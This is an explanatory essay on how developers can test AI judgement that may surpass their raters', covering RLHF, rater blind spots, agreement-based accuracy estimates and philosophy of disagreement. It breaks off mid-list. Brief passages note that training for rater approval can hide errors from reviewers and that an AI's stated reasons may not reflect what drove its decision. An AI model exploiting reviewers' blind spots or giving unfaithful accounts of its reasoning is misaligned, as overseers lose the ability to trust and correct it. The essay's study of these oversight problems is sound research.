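# Validating AI judgement that may be better than the evaluator's own

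## Why is judgement better than the evaluator's hard to test?

For many of the questions people ask an AI system, the only available measure of a good answer is other people's opinion. Developers pay raters to assess the system's answers and count how often the system and the raters agree. This method works while the raters have better judgement than the system. If the system's judgement becomes better than theirs, they may reject its better answers and approve answers that only repeat their own mistakes. Any evaluator has this problem, whether a rater, an expert panel, a developer or another AI. It is especially awkward for practical judgement, which is deciding what to do or advise in a particular situation where the facts are uncertain and several values are at stake.

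Suppose a 78-year-old widow asks an AI system whether she should lend her savings to her son, whose business is failing. Three raters all say she should refuse, but the AI recommends a small loan on written terms. The developer scores the AI's answer as an error, but three different explanations could account for the raters' vote.

The AI may be wrong, because a written agreement protects a lender only if the borrower can pay or the lender is willing to sue, and a mother is unlikely to sue her son. The AI may have proposed a compromise that sounds balanced but only slightly slows her losses.

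The raters may be wrong. Perhaps all three have read about old people whose relatives emptied their accounts, and they assume her case is the same. They may consider the money she could lose but not the harm that refusing would do her. They may also overlook that a woman who refuses at first can give in a few months later and hand over everything without a written agreement.

Alternatively, nobody may have made a mistake. The raters put her security in old age first, while the AI's answer gives more weight to her wish to help her son and her right to risk her own money. Good advice then depends on a contested standard of good judgement, one on which informed and reasonable people disagree.

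### How raters' judgements test and train a model

The simplest kind of test compares a model's answers with judgements that people have already made. *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (Huyen, 2025) gives the example of fraud detection, where professional analysts label transactions as fraudulent or honest and the developer compares those labels with the model's classifications of the same transactions. Nobody can list in advance every acceptable answer to a question like the widow's, so raters read the system's answers and either score them against a written rubric or say which of two they prefer.

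Developers often have a second AI do this reading, then check its verdicts against people's. Huyen reports a 2023 experiment in which verdicts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched human verdicts on chatbot answers 85 per cent of the time, while the humans matched one another 81 per cent of the time. This is reassuring if the humans were right. An AI judge with better judgement than theirs would have scored lower, because each time it correctly disagreed with them would have counted as an error.

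These tests lack an answer key (also called "ground truth"), which is a set of correct answers that someone has established independently of the judgement under test. Raters' labels are more judgement of the same kind, even though they look like an answer key and scoring programs treat them as one.

Developers also use raters' judgements to build the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers.

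One reason *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives for using comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A rater can therefore improve a system that already writes better than she does. But she still has to recognise the better answer, and she may not be able to when the answers depend on practical judgement.

The usual mathematics, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, is short. The reward model gives each answer to a question a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

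P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make these probabilities match the raters' choices. The equation has no term for whether refusal is the better advice in the widow's case. If raters prefer refusal over the small loan in that case and in others like it, refusal gets the higher score, and the last step of training makes the language model more likely to advise it.

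*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that human ratings are used both to train models and as the truth against which benchmarks measure them. An error that the raters share can therefore enter a model in training and go undetected by the benchmark. Lambert describes a newer stage of training that uses "verifiable rewards" in domains where a correct answer can be confirmed without asking what anyone prefers, but nobody knows how to write such a check for the widow's case.

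### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well a test can measure ability beyond the tester's own depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides useful terms for describing this. The paper is about AI systems that do AI safety research, but its distinctions also apply here.

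A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment are both examples. Huyen describes a program that should find the largest number that divides two others. If it is given 15 and 20 and returns anything but 5, it is wrong. A tester can check this without being able to write the program, no matter how much cleverer the program's author is.

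Even in mathematics, it isn't always clear whether a proof should pass. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model blind-graded 25 proofs that a consensus of AI judges had passed and a human grader had failed. It agreed with the human on 15 and with the judges on 10. Some disputes turned on matters such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which depends on the competition's standards, so a stronger mathematician has no special authority to settle them.

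Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, but many are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues also consider writing easy to supervise, on the grounds that people give a reliable signal about it. A developer can reasonably trust raters on such tasks without being able to say what the raters are responding to.

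Bowkis and colleagues call other fuzzy tasks hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Their example is the aether, the invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have marked down anyone who denied that it existed. Physicists eventually gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics could correct itself because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test, but Bowkis and colleagues note that the same process works less well in psychology. On hard-to-supervise tasks, reviewers' approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training for approval may even leave the errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

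An error of this sort is a blind spot, or a systematic error that evaluators share and do not notice. Hiring more raters reduces random error but does not remove a blind spot. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and adding raters raises that figure further. If all of them misjudge questions about ageing parents and money in the same way, three hundred raters will be as wrong as three, though the result will look more reliable.

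The widow's question is plainly fuzzy. It is also hard to supervise if the raters have a blind spot about cases like hers, and we cannot tell from their verdicts alone whether they do.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker evaluator judge the work of a more capable AI. One common idea is to break a hard question into easier ones. A rater who cannot say whether the widow should lend might still be able to check whether she could live on her pension if the money never came back, and whether the written terms would stand up in court. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the parts will also need judgement and that experts will disagree about them. In the widow's case, one such part is surely how much weight to give her wish to help her son. Breaking the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an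 open question how far that is true of the research tasks they are concerned with.

### When the raters hold different standards

Calling human judgement flawed assumes that there is a correct answer, but a request for advice may have several defensible ones. The study by Jafari and colleagues shows in unusual detail how this affects a test. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a rubric together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more over answers about suicide and self-harm than over answers about attention-deficit disorder.

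One factor was whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Both rules are defensible, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores applies a standard that neither of them holds.

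A sample of three psychiatrists is too small to show how common such splits are. An intraclass correlation can also be low because the rated answers differ little in quality, so that even modest disagreements between raters are larger than the differences between answers. But carelessness is unlikely to produce a pattern that holds in 163 of 170 cases, and the interviews give a reason for it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard (2026)* similarly treats expert disagreement in general as something to study rather than noise to remove.

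Standards can also be too unsettled to test against. For an astronomy pilot in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers classified the outcomes of 90 cases and agreed at a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two leading AI models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. This suggests that the models applied some standard consistently, but they could both be wrong, so their agreement isn't enough to justify using their classifications as the reference.

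### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Psychologists study something close to practical judgement under the name of wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe it as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve, because the values at stake share no common scale, say, or because nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Rules of thumb supply candidate answers to such problems, but the rules conflict. "Stand by your family" tells the widow one thing and "never lend what you can't afford to lose" tells her another. A wise person therefore also needs ways of choosing among rules, and the main theories converge on four skills:

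- **Context sensitivity** is noticing what sets this case apart. The son's business may be failing because one customer pays late, or because nobody wants what it sells.
- **Intellectual humility** is knowing what one does not know, such as how much the widow needs to live on.
- **Balancing interests** means weighing her security against her son's livelihood, and perhaps against the claims of her other children, over the short and the long term.
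- **Integrating perspectives** means bringing together how the loan looks to her, to him and to a lawyer who has seen such loans before.

A scorer can look up whether a claim about the current interest rate is right, but can't check any of the four skills that way. An answer with more hedges isn't necessarily humbler in the sense that matters, because an adviser should express doubt only when it lacks the facts. The scorer therefore has to know what information the adviser had. Johnson and colleagues add that a test case must have enough detail to resemble a real situation, and that the scorer must judge the reasoning as well as the result, since an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Studies of wise reasoning in people usually have raters score written reflections against set criteria, so this method still depends on raters. Among the questions Johnson and colleagues leave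 open are whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom and, if so, "how would we humans know?"

### How well today's systems judge

Whether today's AI systems judge better than their raters is an open empirical question, and the answer varies by domain. Standard benchmark scores help answer it less than one might expect. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, argues that suites of software tasks contain too few fuzzy tasks and so may overstate what systems can do on long real-world projects.

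Several studies have found faults in AI judgement. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested three models on ambiguous social situations and found that only 9 of 72 answers left the interpretation open; the others settled on one or gave advice that presupposed one. One of the models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer systems may do better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had an AI predict how expert scientists would assess criticisms of published papers. The AI sometimes predicted disagreement where the experts agreed, often because they shared standards of their field that it did not apply. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether 50 medical answers had shown appropriate uncertainty, but the clinicians also differed from each other, passing 52 and 70 per cent of the answers.

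These are reasons for caution about current systems, but all three studies took human judgement as the standard, whether that of the experts, the clinicians or the researchers who classified the answers. A study designed this way can show that an AI falls short of people but not that it surpasses them, because it would mark the AI wrong wherever the AI judged better than the people who set the standard.

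## What does it show when an AI and its raters disagree?

If an AI and a rater give different answers to a yes/no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how reliable each is.

Suppose the AI answers correctly with probability a and the rater with probability r. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that the AI got a question wrong tells you nothing about whether the rater did. They can then disagree in two ways. The AI is right and the rater wrong with probability a(1 − r), and the rater is right and the AI wrong with probability r(1 − a). Given a disagreement, the probability that the AI is right is therefore

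a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)].

For a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time, this works out as follows:

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

The result is easier to remember as odds. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being right, and the rater, who is right 80 per cent of the time, has 4 to 1 odds. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the AI is right.

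A developer who counts every disagreement as the AI's error will therefore be mostly right if the AI is weak, but mostly wrong if it is strong. She can't use the formula to find out which kind she has, because it requires *a*, the value she is trying to measure.

In the widow's case, three raters voted against the AI. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and all four err independently, then the AI is right in only 12 per cent of the cases where all three raters disagree with it. If the raters instead all err on exactly the same questions, their three votes provide no more evidence than one, and the figure goes back up to 69 per cent.

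### What agreement measures

The last row of the table shows a problem with using agreement as a score. A perfect AI agrees with these raters only 80 per cent of the time, because it disagrees with them whenever they are wrong. An AI that copies all their errors agrees with them 100 per cent of the time but is right only 80 per cent of the time. A developer who keeps whichever version agrees most with the raters will therefore keep the one that copies their errors.

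Agreement between an AI and a rater is good evidence when their errors are independent. If an AI with 90 per cent accuracy and a rater with 80 per cent then give the same answer, that answer is right 97 per cent of the time. If the AI copies the rater, the answer they share is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the rater's answer alone.

### Three judges and no answer key

Independent errors would also give the developer a way round the missing answer key. Two judges i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

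agreement(i, j) = a_i·a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j),

which rearranges to

2·agreement(i, j) − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

The quantity 2a − 1 measures how far a judge is above chance. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three judges give three equations with three unknowns, which a developer can solve using only a record of who agreed with whom.

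Take an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and two humans who are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The AI agrees with the better human on 0.74 of the questions and with the weaker one on 0.66, and the humans agree with each other on 0.62. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To find the AI's accuracy, multiply the two figures that involve the AI and divide by the one that doesn't: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.9. (The other root, −0.8, would mean that all three judges do worse than a coin, which one has to rule out on other grounds.)

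Now let the humans share some of their errors. Each is exactly as accurate as before, and the AI's errors are still independent of theirs, but both humans are now wrong on 15 questions in a hundred instead of 6. As a result they agree on 0.80 of the questions instead of 0.62. The same calculation gives very different answers:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the humans share errors |
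| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| First human | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Second human | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The calculation attributes the humans' extra agreement to skill and lowers the AI's estimated accuracy because the AI doesn't share in that agreement. The best judge of the three now looks like the worst, and the error can't be detected from the three agreement figures, because the wrong accuracies fit them perfectly.

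Adding more human raters doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the AI is always right, and the humans all rely on a shared opinion that is right on 80 per cent of the questions. Each human follows that opinion 95 per cent of the time and departs from it at random otherwise, so each is right 77 per cent of the time. The AI then agrees with each human on 77 per cent of the questions, and any two humans agree with each other on 90.5 per cent. From these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of 95 per cent for the humans and 80 per cent for the AI. The result is the same for a hundred humans as for two, because here the formula measures closeness to the shared opinion.

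Errors can also coincide without any shared bias, because some questions are hard for everybody. Anyone who uses the three-judge estimate has to argue that neither shared bias nor shared difficulty is making the errors coincide, and they can't establish this from the votes alone.

### Bounds instead of estimates

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, without estimating each judge's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the average rater's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

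The ceiling comes from how often the raters agree with one another. Two raters agree at least whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that raters' successes go together, in the sense that a rater is at least as likely to be right on the questions another rater gets right as on questions in general. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. It follows that in a large group the average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. If the members of such a group agree on 64 per cent of questions, they are right at most 80 per cent of the time on average. (With only a few raters the guaranteed ceiling is somewhat higher.)

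The floor is the model's rate of agreement with the raters' combined verdict, such as a majority vote. A model that agrees with a correct verdict is also correct. The proof assumes that when the verdict is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it agrees with the verdict. Under that assumption, the model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the raters.

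Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on puzzles with known answers, and both held. They generated images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and had ten online workers say which colour, or which shape, was the most common. They then applied the bounds to published results on two standard language tests, each with several human labels per item. The first test involves judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The ceiling for the average human was 96.0 per cent, and the best model agreed with the combined labels 97.1 per cent of the time. Because the test had only 1,821 items, their confidence that this model was better than the average human was at most 62 per cent. The second test involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling was 90.4 per cent and the best model reached 91.9 per cent. With 10,000 items, the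 confidence was over 99.9 per cent.

All of this depends on the assumptions, especially the one behind the floor. If a model copied the majority verdict on every question, mistakes included, the floor would put its accuracy at 100 per cent. The assumption is false for such a model, but nobody could tell that from the votes. In the example of the received opinion, the bounds fail differently. The perfect AI agrees with the majority about 80 per cent of the time, which is below the humans' ceiling of about 95 per cent, so it is never certified. The ceiling remains valid when raters share errors, but it rises with their agreement until hardly any judge could exceed it.

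Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. That is sensible for tasks involving sentences and coloured shapes, but it can't be done for questions such as what a widow should do with her savings, because nobody has the true answers.

### How far to trust an adviser

An evaluator who has no true answers to check an AI against must judge its reliability some other way. Philosophers who study disagreement have asked what such a judgement may legitimately be based on. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines that you watch a horse race with a friend whom you consider just as good a judge of races as you are. You think Horse A won, but your friend thinks Horse B did. Elga argues that you should now think each of you equally likely to be right.

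Elga argues that anything else would let you raise your opinion of your own judgement without good reason. Suppose it were reasonable to be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict whenever you and your friend disagreed. After many races, without seeing any official results, you would be almost certain that you had been right more often than your friend, and therefore that you were the better judge. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd even if you really are the better judge, because comparing your verdicts with hers gave you no evidence of it.

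A developer bootstraps in this way if she counts every disagreement as an AI error and then cites the number of errors as proof that the raters judge better. An enthusiast makes the same mistake if he counts every disagreement as a human error and concludes that the AI is superhuman.

Elga's general rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than you. Before thinking a question through, you estimate the probability that you would be right if you and the adviser disagreed. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. The adviser is your peer if the probability is 50 per cent, your superior if it is lower, and your inferior if it is higher. For yes/no questions with independent errors, the formula at the start of this section gives the probability.

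The rule lets you take the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. You may also favour it if you both work out your share of a modest restaurant bill and you get $28 while she gets $280, because you would have said beforehand that such an absurd answer was probably a mistake. A rater who sees an AI advise the widow to sell her house to pay for her son's office furniture may reason the same way. Elga adds that this reasoning is weaker if the other side finds your answer equally absurd and has turned out to be right in about half of such cases.

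Elga also separates an adviser's information from her judgement. Suppose a good weather forecaster says there is a 5 per cent chance of rain, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5 per cent. Likewise, if the raters know that the son has already defaulted on two loans and the AI does not, their disagreement is little evidence of who judges better. The raters' view should be compared with what the AI would advise if it knew about the defaults.

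Some philosophers think people may favour their own side more than this. On the "extra weight" view, your own assessment counts for somewhat more because it is yours. On the "right reasons" view, which Elga takes from Thomas Kelly, whoever has in fact assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original view. This may be true as an account of rationality, but it doesn't help in a test, because the raters and the AI both think they have assessed the evidence correctly.

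### When the surrounding questions are disputed too

Elga denies that meeting peers halfway would require thoughtful people to give up their opinions on almost every moral and political question. He imagines Ann and Beth, two friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Beth is as clever, honest and well informed as Ann. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether a correct ethical theory gives an important place to rights, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to get that question right, and she need not treat Beth as a peer.

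This differs from a disagreement about multiplication, where Ann could judge Beth's ability from Beth's training and track record without taking a view on the disputed answer. One objection is that Ann has no right to assume her views on the allied questions are correct, so she should treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement. Elga replies that if Ann set aside everything in the cluster, too little of her ethical outlook would remain for there to be a fact about how reliable she considered Beth. She might still think Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but her view of whether those talents predict good ethical judgement depends partly on her ethical outlook. Elga's view therefore doesn't settle how Ann should respond to the disagreement.

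In practice, Elga says, people will defer most to advisers whose views on related matters resemble their own. He insists that they can still listen open-mindedly to opposing arguments, and that where people share much of their outlook, his view requires far more deference than most of them show. This seems reasonable guidance for Ann, but it has a serious drawback as a way of testing an AI. An evaluator who thinks adult children should be independent will find the AI's advice on care homes, inheritance and family businesses slightly wrong, and will therefore give less weight to its advice on the loan. If the AI's judgement is better than hers across these related questions, each one she adds to the test will count against it.

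### The demand for an independent check

The evaluator lacks an independent check, a way to confirm a judge's reliability without relying on her own opinion of the disputed question. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that controversial moral questions have no such check. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out McGrath's argument and the dispute that followed.

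McGrath challenges beliefs that other people dispute when you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are. A belief can be publicly controversial without being in this position. Many people reject evolution, for example, but the public can identify the experts on the subject, and those experts agree. McGrath says that for moral experts there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". The people one tradition admires as wise contradict those admired by another, and philosophers still disagree after centuries of study. She grants that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but argues that neither we nor they can tell who they are. The same reasoning would apply to an AI with excellent moral judgement.

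Nathan King objected that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement. McGrath accepted this in 2011. She had already allowed that one may discount people whose view rests entirely on fallacious arguments. But she asked whether one side in any current controversy clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that this does happen, and gives the disputes over same-sex marriage and the equality of women as examples. He also notes that nobody has an independent check showing that financial interests distort moral views in particular. People infer it from how such interests distort judgement about other things.

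Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, rejects McGrath's requirement that knowledge be backed by an independent check. Many people in the fairly recent past believed that slavery was permissible, and no independent check favors our view over theirs. If knowledge required such a check, we would not know that slavery is wrong. Fakhri argues that we have much stronger reasons to think we do know this than to accept McGrath's requirement.

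Fakhri's reply seems right about slavery, and an evaluator needs no independent check to fail an AI that defends it. But the reply doesn't apply far beyond such cases. Few raters could claim to know with nearly as much certainty that the widow should refuse her son, and a confident slaveholder could have given the same reply to an abolitionist. King's point is more useful for testing because it shows that evaluators can sometimes find a reason to distrust a judge without first settling who is right. They can ask whether the raters relied on a false belief about how courts treat family loans, or whether the developer earns more when the AI's advice pleases users. Professional credentials are another possible substitute for an independent check, though evaluators would then need a reason to trust whoever grants them. Later outcomes are also a possible substitute, at least where the two sides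 predicted different things.

### When "right" has no agreed meaning

So far, a and r have each been a single probability of giving the right answer. If people disagree about what counts as right, both are undefined until we specify a standard.

In the example of the received opinion, the AI was perfect and the humans followed an opinion that was right on 80 per cent of the questions. In a variant of that example, the two sides start from different but defensible standards of advice. The humans' standard puts security first, and the AI's gives more weight to the freedom to take risks. The standards recommend the same thing in 80 per cent of cases. The AI always applies the freedom standard correctly, and each human applies the security standard correctly 95 per cent of the time.

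The agreement figures are the same as before, at 77 per cent between the AI and each human and 90.5 per cent between any two humans. By the freedom standard, the AI is 100 per cent accurate and the humans 77 per cent, while by the security standard, the AI is 80 per cent accurate and the humans 95 per cent. The developer can't tell from the votes whether her raters have a blind spot or a reasonable view that the AI doesn't share, and collecting more votes from people like them won't help. In some methods, raters also predict one another's answers, which gives her more information, but she can't tell from predictions alone which standard is better.

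In one real case, two psychiatrists marked the AI's disclaimers by different rules. Each could have called the other wrong on almost every disputed answer and been correct by their own rule.

Not every disagreement can be excused in this way. If an AI told the widow to hand over all her savings that afternoon, with nothing in writing, it would be wrong by both the security standard and any sensible version of the freedom standard. A developer can mark an answer wrong when no reasonable standard supports it, without having to choose among the reasonable standards.

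### Splitting a disagreement into parts

A single disagreement about what to advise can combine several smaller ones. The AI and its raters may predict different facts, weigh the values at stake differently, or agree on both but apply a shared principle differently to the case. Each kind of disagreement needs a different test, so it is worth finding out which are present.

Suppose the widow has £60,000 and the AI proposes a loan of £10,000. Assume for simplicity that a written loan now would stop her from handing over the rest later. The raters think there is an 80 per cent chance that the son will never repay the loan, and only a 5 per cent chance that, if she refuses, she will give in later and lose everything. On their figures a loan costs her £8,000 on average and a refusal £3,000, so they advise refusal. The AI puts the risk of default at 50 per cent and the risk that she later gives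 in at 30 per cent. On its figures a loan costs £5,000 on average and a refusal £18,000, so it advises the loan. Both sides want to minimise her expected loss, and they disagree only about what is likely to happen. The developer can confirm this by giving the AI the raters' probabilities and checking that it then advises refusal.

If the AI accepts the raters' probabilities and still advises the loan, it and the raters probably weigh values differently. On those figures, lending costs the widow £5,000 more than refusing. The AI's advice implies that helping her son is worth at least that much, and the raters disagree. The widow is the obvious person to ask. If she would happily pay £5,000 to give her son a last chance, raters who mark the loan as an error are substituting their values for hers. They may still have a reason to do so if they believe an adviser should protect people from generosity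 they will regret, though that standard is itself contested.

The AI and its raters may also agree about the probabilities and the values but disagree about whether a term they both use applies to the case. Both might hold that an adviser should respect a competent adult's choice unless somebody is pressuring her. The son telephones every evening to talk about the business. The AI takes the calls as ordinary family worry and the raters take them as pressure, though they may agree on every other fact about the calls.

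The formula and the three-judge estimate apply most naturally to the predicted facts, because whether such sons repay such loans has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. McGrath's demand is hardest to meet in disagreements about values and application, though comparing a case with others on which everyone agrees can narrow a dispute about application.

The split between factual and moral disagreements is seldom clean. Someone who disapproves of the loan may therefore rate the business's prospects lower than the accounts warrant, and whether the son is "exploiting" his mother is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. The split also rests on the substantial assumption that both the raters and the AI give their real reasons. Even so, a developer learns more from a rough split than from a count of disagreements. She can make one only if the raters have recorded the reasons for their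 votes, and most rating schemes don't collect them.

### Keeping disagreement on the record

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers routinely discard information about disagreement among raters. Raters usually work alone, the developer combines their labels by majority vote or averaging, and the published dataset doesn't record any disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step in development that suppresses relevant disagreement without justification.

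Earlier research in philosophy, psychology and the study of organisations provides several reasons for thinking that disagreement improves knowledge. People with different backgrounds bring different skills and information, so their errors are less likely to coincide. Members of groups that have lived with a particular injustice, and thought about it together, may recognise instances of it that outsiders miss. People who expect contradiction prepare better arguments and examine their opponents' arguments more closely. Finally, disagreement is evidence about reliability. If you trust a system that detects hate speech and then learn that the people who labelled its training data often disagreed, you have reason to trust it less.

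In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator spots a subtle privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so they vote the answer safe, and the majority vote records her as an outlier even though the question has a correct answer and she gave it. Fazelpour and Fleisher use such cases to argue against the common assumption that disagreement is worth preserving only on subjective questions, as a matter of fairness, and is noise on all others. They think disagreement is most informative on tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge, and the widow's case is all three.

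They do not claim that every minority opinion should be kept. In their view, the insight comes from experience and collective reflection, not group membership alone, so adding people from a given group does not guarantee it. They advise recording each rater's label, asking for the reasons behind it, and letting raters who disagree answer one another, though they acknowledge that discussion takes time and causes friction.

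Discussion also makes it harder to estimate accuracy from agreement, because raters' errors are no longer independent once they have talked. Anyone using the three-judge calculation will mistake a persuasive colleague's influence for skill. A developer who wants both the accuracy estimate and the benefits of discussion can collect independent verdicts before the raters talk. The evaluator who noticed the privacy risk would then be the only dissenter in the first round, and her colleagues could learn why in the discussion.

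Raters' reasons also help show whether they reached their opinions independently. Ten raters who all cite the same newspaper story give a developer little more evidence than one of them would. If one cites the widow's pension, another contract law and a third her own experience of lending to a brother, their agreement is stronger evidence, because those lines of reasoning are less likely to all be wrong.

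### Language models and human judges

In one legal experiment, an AI and human experts disagreed, and it is disputed which of them erred. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters vary whether the defendant is described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. GPT-4o, like law students who had taken part in the original experiment, was strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

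GPT-4o was a poor judge if the experiment is scored like an ordinary benchmark, with the judges' decisions as the answer key, but it was better than the judges if precedent is the answer key. Posner and Saran say the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and ask whether that made it a better or worse judge. They conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have not settled in centuries. Formalists think judges should apply the rules and ignore how likeable the defendant is, while legal realists hold that considerations such as fairness shape judicial decisions, and may think that they should.

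Every subject worked from the same simulated case, so different information probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much sympathy should weigh against precedent. Comparing the judges with the students doesn't settle it. Most people would say that law students aren't qualified to be judges, but a formalist can reply that the students were right on this point and experience had corrupted the judges. Like Ann and Beth, each side relies on its own view in the dispute to interpret the evidence about who judges well.

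In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment on the more technical question of which state's or country's law should govern a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes. The judges' errors are stronger evidence against them, since a formalist and a realist can agree that misreading the facts is an error. Their other departures from the rules are harder to interpret. Some legal tests are designed to leave room for discretion, and a judge who departs from the most literal reading of such a test may be using it as intended. Posner himself asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", and suggested that the models' consistency might be a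 weakness.

He also warned that the legal arguments an AI produces may not be what led to its decision. If so, its opinions won't reliably show whether it gave sympathy no weight or gave it some and wrote as though it hadn't. The experiments are more informative here because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. They change one feature of the case and record whether the decision changes.

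*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, so it uses the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did, which the paper takes to suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

If judges' errors cancel out, a model that comes closer to their average than individual judges do is also more accurate than they are. Suppose five judges would give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years for the same offence. A model that always answers with the average, 4 years, gets a perfect score, while the judges differ from the average by a mean of 1.2 years. If 4 years is the right sentence, the model's score is accurate. But if the judges as a group are too harsh and the right sentence is 3 years, a model that answers 3 will score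 worse than one that answers 4. Closeness to the average shows only that a model has less random error than individual judges.

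## Can people recognise judgement better than their own?

An evaluator who can't tell from the votes which side judges better may hope to tell from the answers. She could read the AI's advice to the widow, notice that it is wiser than anything she would have written, and mark it accordingly. People have long asked whether this is possible. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to be a doctor and find out whether he really is one.

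### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the version of this question that concerns moral experts the credentials problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. People look for a moral expert when they can't work out for themselves what they should do.
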